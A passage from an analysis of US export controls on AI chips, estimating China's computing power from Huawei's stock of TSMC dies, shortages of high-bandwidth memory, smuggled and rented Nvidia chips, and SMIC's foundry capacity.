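The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo are harder to classify. ChinaTalk counts Huawei's chips as domestic and estimates that China has acquired about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together equal about 700,000 H100s. Those chips contain 1.9 million compute dies, and if a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million. It had 2.9 million from TSMC, enough to have supplied all of these chips. Every 910B and 910C that outsiders are known to have opened contained TSMC dies.

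On that assumption, Huawei began 2026 with about 500,000 TSMC dies, enough for around 200,000 more 910Cs. SMIC would then account for roughly 80 per cent of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026. The share could be as low as 60 per cent if some of the earlier chips used SMIC dies, leaving more of the TSMC stock for this year. Either way, the stock should be nearly gone, since Epoch AI's model has Huawei using it up during the year. The dies will have kept Huawei's production going for up to two years after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024.

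### Why memory becomes the limit

An accelerator needs fast memory, and Huawei has not had enough of it for all its dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they put Huawei's output for the year at 805,000 chips, including those with TSMC dies. They attributed the gap to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

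Until recently, nearly all of Huawei's HBM was foreign. Bloomberg Law reported that the TechInsights teardown of the 910C also found components from Samsung and SK Hynix, including older-generation HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

BIS announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. That is enough memory for 875,000 910Cs, which is more than the total number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. A government that plans to tighten a foundry rule should expect a similar rush of orders if it gives notice.

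Some HBM kept reaching China after the deadline. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. They believe the scheme stopped after they exposed it in early 2025. Epoch AI still allows for smuggled memory in 2026, but it infers the amount from jumps in the distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

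Chinese production is the other source, and the evidence on it conflicts. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC will supply enough HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's figure is too high or the memory comes from somewhere else. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's computing power for the year would be about 14 per cent lower.

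Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than $37,000, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300 at about $40,000, and its peak speed is nearly seven times that of the 950DT.

Huawei has found a partial way round the shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that it could not make even 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the 950PR, which probably uses something close to the low-power memory in phones, though Huawei presents it as HBM of its own design. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C, but Huawei intends it for the stage at which a model reads a user's prompt,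 which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. The 950PR makes up half of Huawei's units for 2026 and about 43 per cent of their computing power, and it does not depend on the supply of ordinary HBM.

Epoch AI calculates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output would grow to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. The HBM controls therefore delay Huawei by several years, and this delay does not depend on the foundry rule, which puts no duty on memory makers.

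### Older nodes, analog chips and photonic chips

A designer can avoid the foundry presumption by using a process older than 16/14 nanometres or by doing the arithmetic without digital logic.

Google's first TPU, made on an older 28-nanometre process and dating from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. About 22 of them would match an H100's peak speed, but together they would have less than a quarter of its memory bandwidth. A modern 28-nanometre design could do better, particularly with HBM, but it would need a lot of silicon and electricity. Extending the foundry rule to such nodes would bring in huge numbers of chips for cars and appliances, and SMIC can make 28-nanometre chips anyway.

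Analog chips represent numbers as voltages or currents. In 2021 the American company Mythic introduced the M1076, an analog chip made on a 40-nanometre process. It stores a model's weights in flash memory cells, which act as adjustable resistors. When the chip applies voltages to the cells, the current through each one is the product of an input and a weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire. This uses very little power, but the M1076 peaks at 25 trillion operations per second, about one eightieth of an H100's peak. It holds 80 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need nearly 900 chips.

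Photonic chips do the multiplication with light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported a photonic processor that performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 1,050, or 7 per cent of an H100's. The package also contained about 50 billion ordinary transistors, because a photonic processor still needs digital circuits to store data and control the optics. If those circuits are on an advanced node, the package fails the transistor test like any other large chip, so for now the rule may still reach some photonic processors.

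Nobody seems to publish a total for analog and photonic AI chips, but it must be tiny. ChinaTalk's inventory includes companies that had shipped as few as 12,000 accelerators, yet it counts no analog or photonic products. Mythic would have had to sell about 1.6 million M1076s to supply even 0.1 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and there is no sign that it or any similar company has sold nearly that many.

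### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled Nvidia processors are first made to fill a lawful order from an approved designer, so TSMC sees no sign of a violation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figure is 452,000.

Publicly alleged diversion cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, although the indictment traces only $510 million of it to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Lawmakers and states are now asking whether Nvidia skirted the export rules, according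 to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. These are allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

The total depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI had to guess was between 10 and 80 per cent. Customs records support the idea that the volume is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

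Requiring governance circuitry at the foundry could help here, because a location block would travel with the chip. Patel and colleagues call location tracking "technically intractable and easy to bypass". That seems too sweeping, since a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near a server in Malaysia.

Renting chips abroad is a larger gap, and has mostly been legal. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The largest share is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from training large models this way, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. The heavy communication in training happens inside the data centre, and Patel and colleagues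 report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud. China's limits on sending data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than distance.

The November 2026 rule now restricts this trade through its licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in or owned from Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the control harder to avoid:

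- Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together towards the threshold.
- US-origin chips stay covered after someone builds them into a foreign-made server.
- Data centres that were already above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service.

Cloud companies would need about 1,350 unconnected data centres to rent out 1.03 million H100-equivalents without crossing the threshold. That is impractical for ByteDance, though a small laboratory could manage with two or three. The rule also doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. How much rented computing power disappears will depend mainly on how many licences BIS grants and how well it can identify cloud companies' customers.

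### Whether strict rules help SMIC

Critics of strict foundry rules argue that any customer TSMC turns away could go to SMIC, and that these orders would pay for new production lines and give SMIC's engineers more practice. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's revenue rose by 36 per cent in a year, that it used 93.7 per cent of its capacity, and that US sanctions have given it a captive market for AI chips. In the following quarter, revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, nine-tenths of it from China.

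These results are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover all of SMIC's nodes. Hsiao attributes the success of Chinese foundries in the first half of 2026 to mature nodes. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive credited the strong third quarter to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems. The foundry rule would have pushed little of this work out of TSMC.

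The main reply to the critics is that SMIC can't accept many more advanced orders. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon, Huawei's closest domestic rival in AI chips, competes with Huawei for the same wafers. Others see memory as the real limit. The two views could both be true, because Huawei needs perhaps a tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers for its accelerators and runs out of high-bandwidth memory first, while smaller designers may struggle to get wafers at all.

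If SMIC's lines are full, pushing ordinary chips to it could even slow China's AI chip production. Patel and colleagues observe that Xiaomi and Oppo have their phone processors made at TSMC, which leaves SMIC freer to make AI chips. If the November amendment drove 10 million phone processors a year to SMIC, they would take about 31,000 wafers at the size and yield in Epoch AI's illustration, enough for roughly 600,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei would make fewer AI chips as a result only if it had the memory for them, and some phone makers would probably buy processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek rather than have their own made at SMIC.

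The critics have a stronger case over five or ten years. Full production lines and higher prices give SMIC money to expand, and if it can keep buying chipmaking machines, the current capacity shortage will not last. But China's push for self-sufficiency began before the US controls. Observers quoted in Ma's article in the state-run Global Times call domestic substitution irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. They have an interest in saying so, but Beijing's spending suggests that they are right. A stricter foundry rule therefore adds some revenue to an effort that China already has plenty of money and reason to pursue. How fast SMIC grows will depend more on whether the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop it from getting the machines it needs.

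### The gaps by computing power

The table ranks the sources of China's computing power around the end of 2025. The figures are ChinaTalk's, except the higher smuggling numbers, which are Epoch AI's, and the last row, which is a rough upper bound based on the comparison with Mythic.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
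| Chinese-designed accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 452,000 to 660,000 | 194,000 to 1.6 million |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Older-node, analog and photonic | Probably under 20,000 | Unknown |

The second row combines two gaps. Up to 700,000 of its H100-equivalents may contain TSMC dies, which would leave as few as 200,000 for everything else, including any chips that other Chinese designers ordered from foreign foundries. Chinese foundries were therefore probably one of the smaller gaps at the end of 2025.

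Chinese-designed chips are also projected to be the fastest-growing source of computing power. If Epoch AI is right about 2026, SMIC's dies will add 540,000 to 720,000 H100-equivalents this year through Huawei alone, while the new control may shrink the rented share. Chinese-designed chips may already be the largest source. The estimated ranges for renting and smuggling overlap so much that it is unclear which is larger, and a single case can change the estimates. After news of the Supermicro charges, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.
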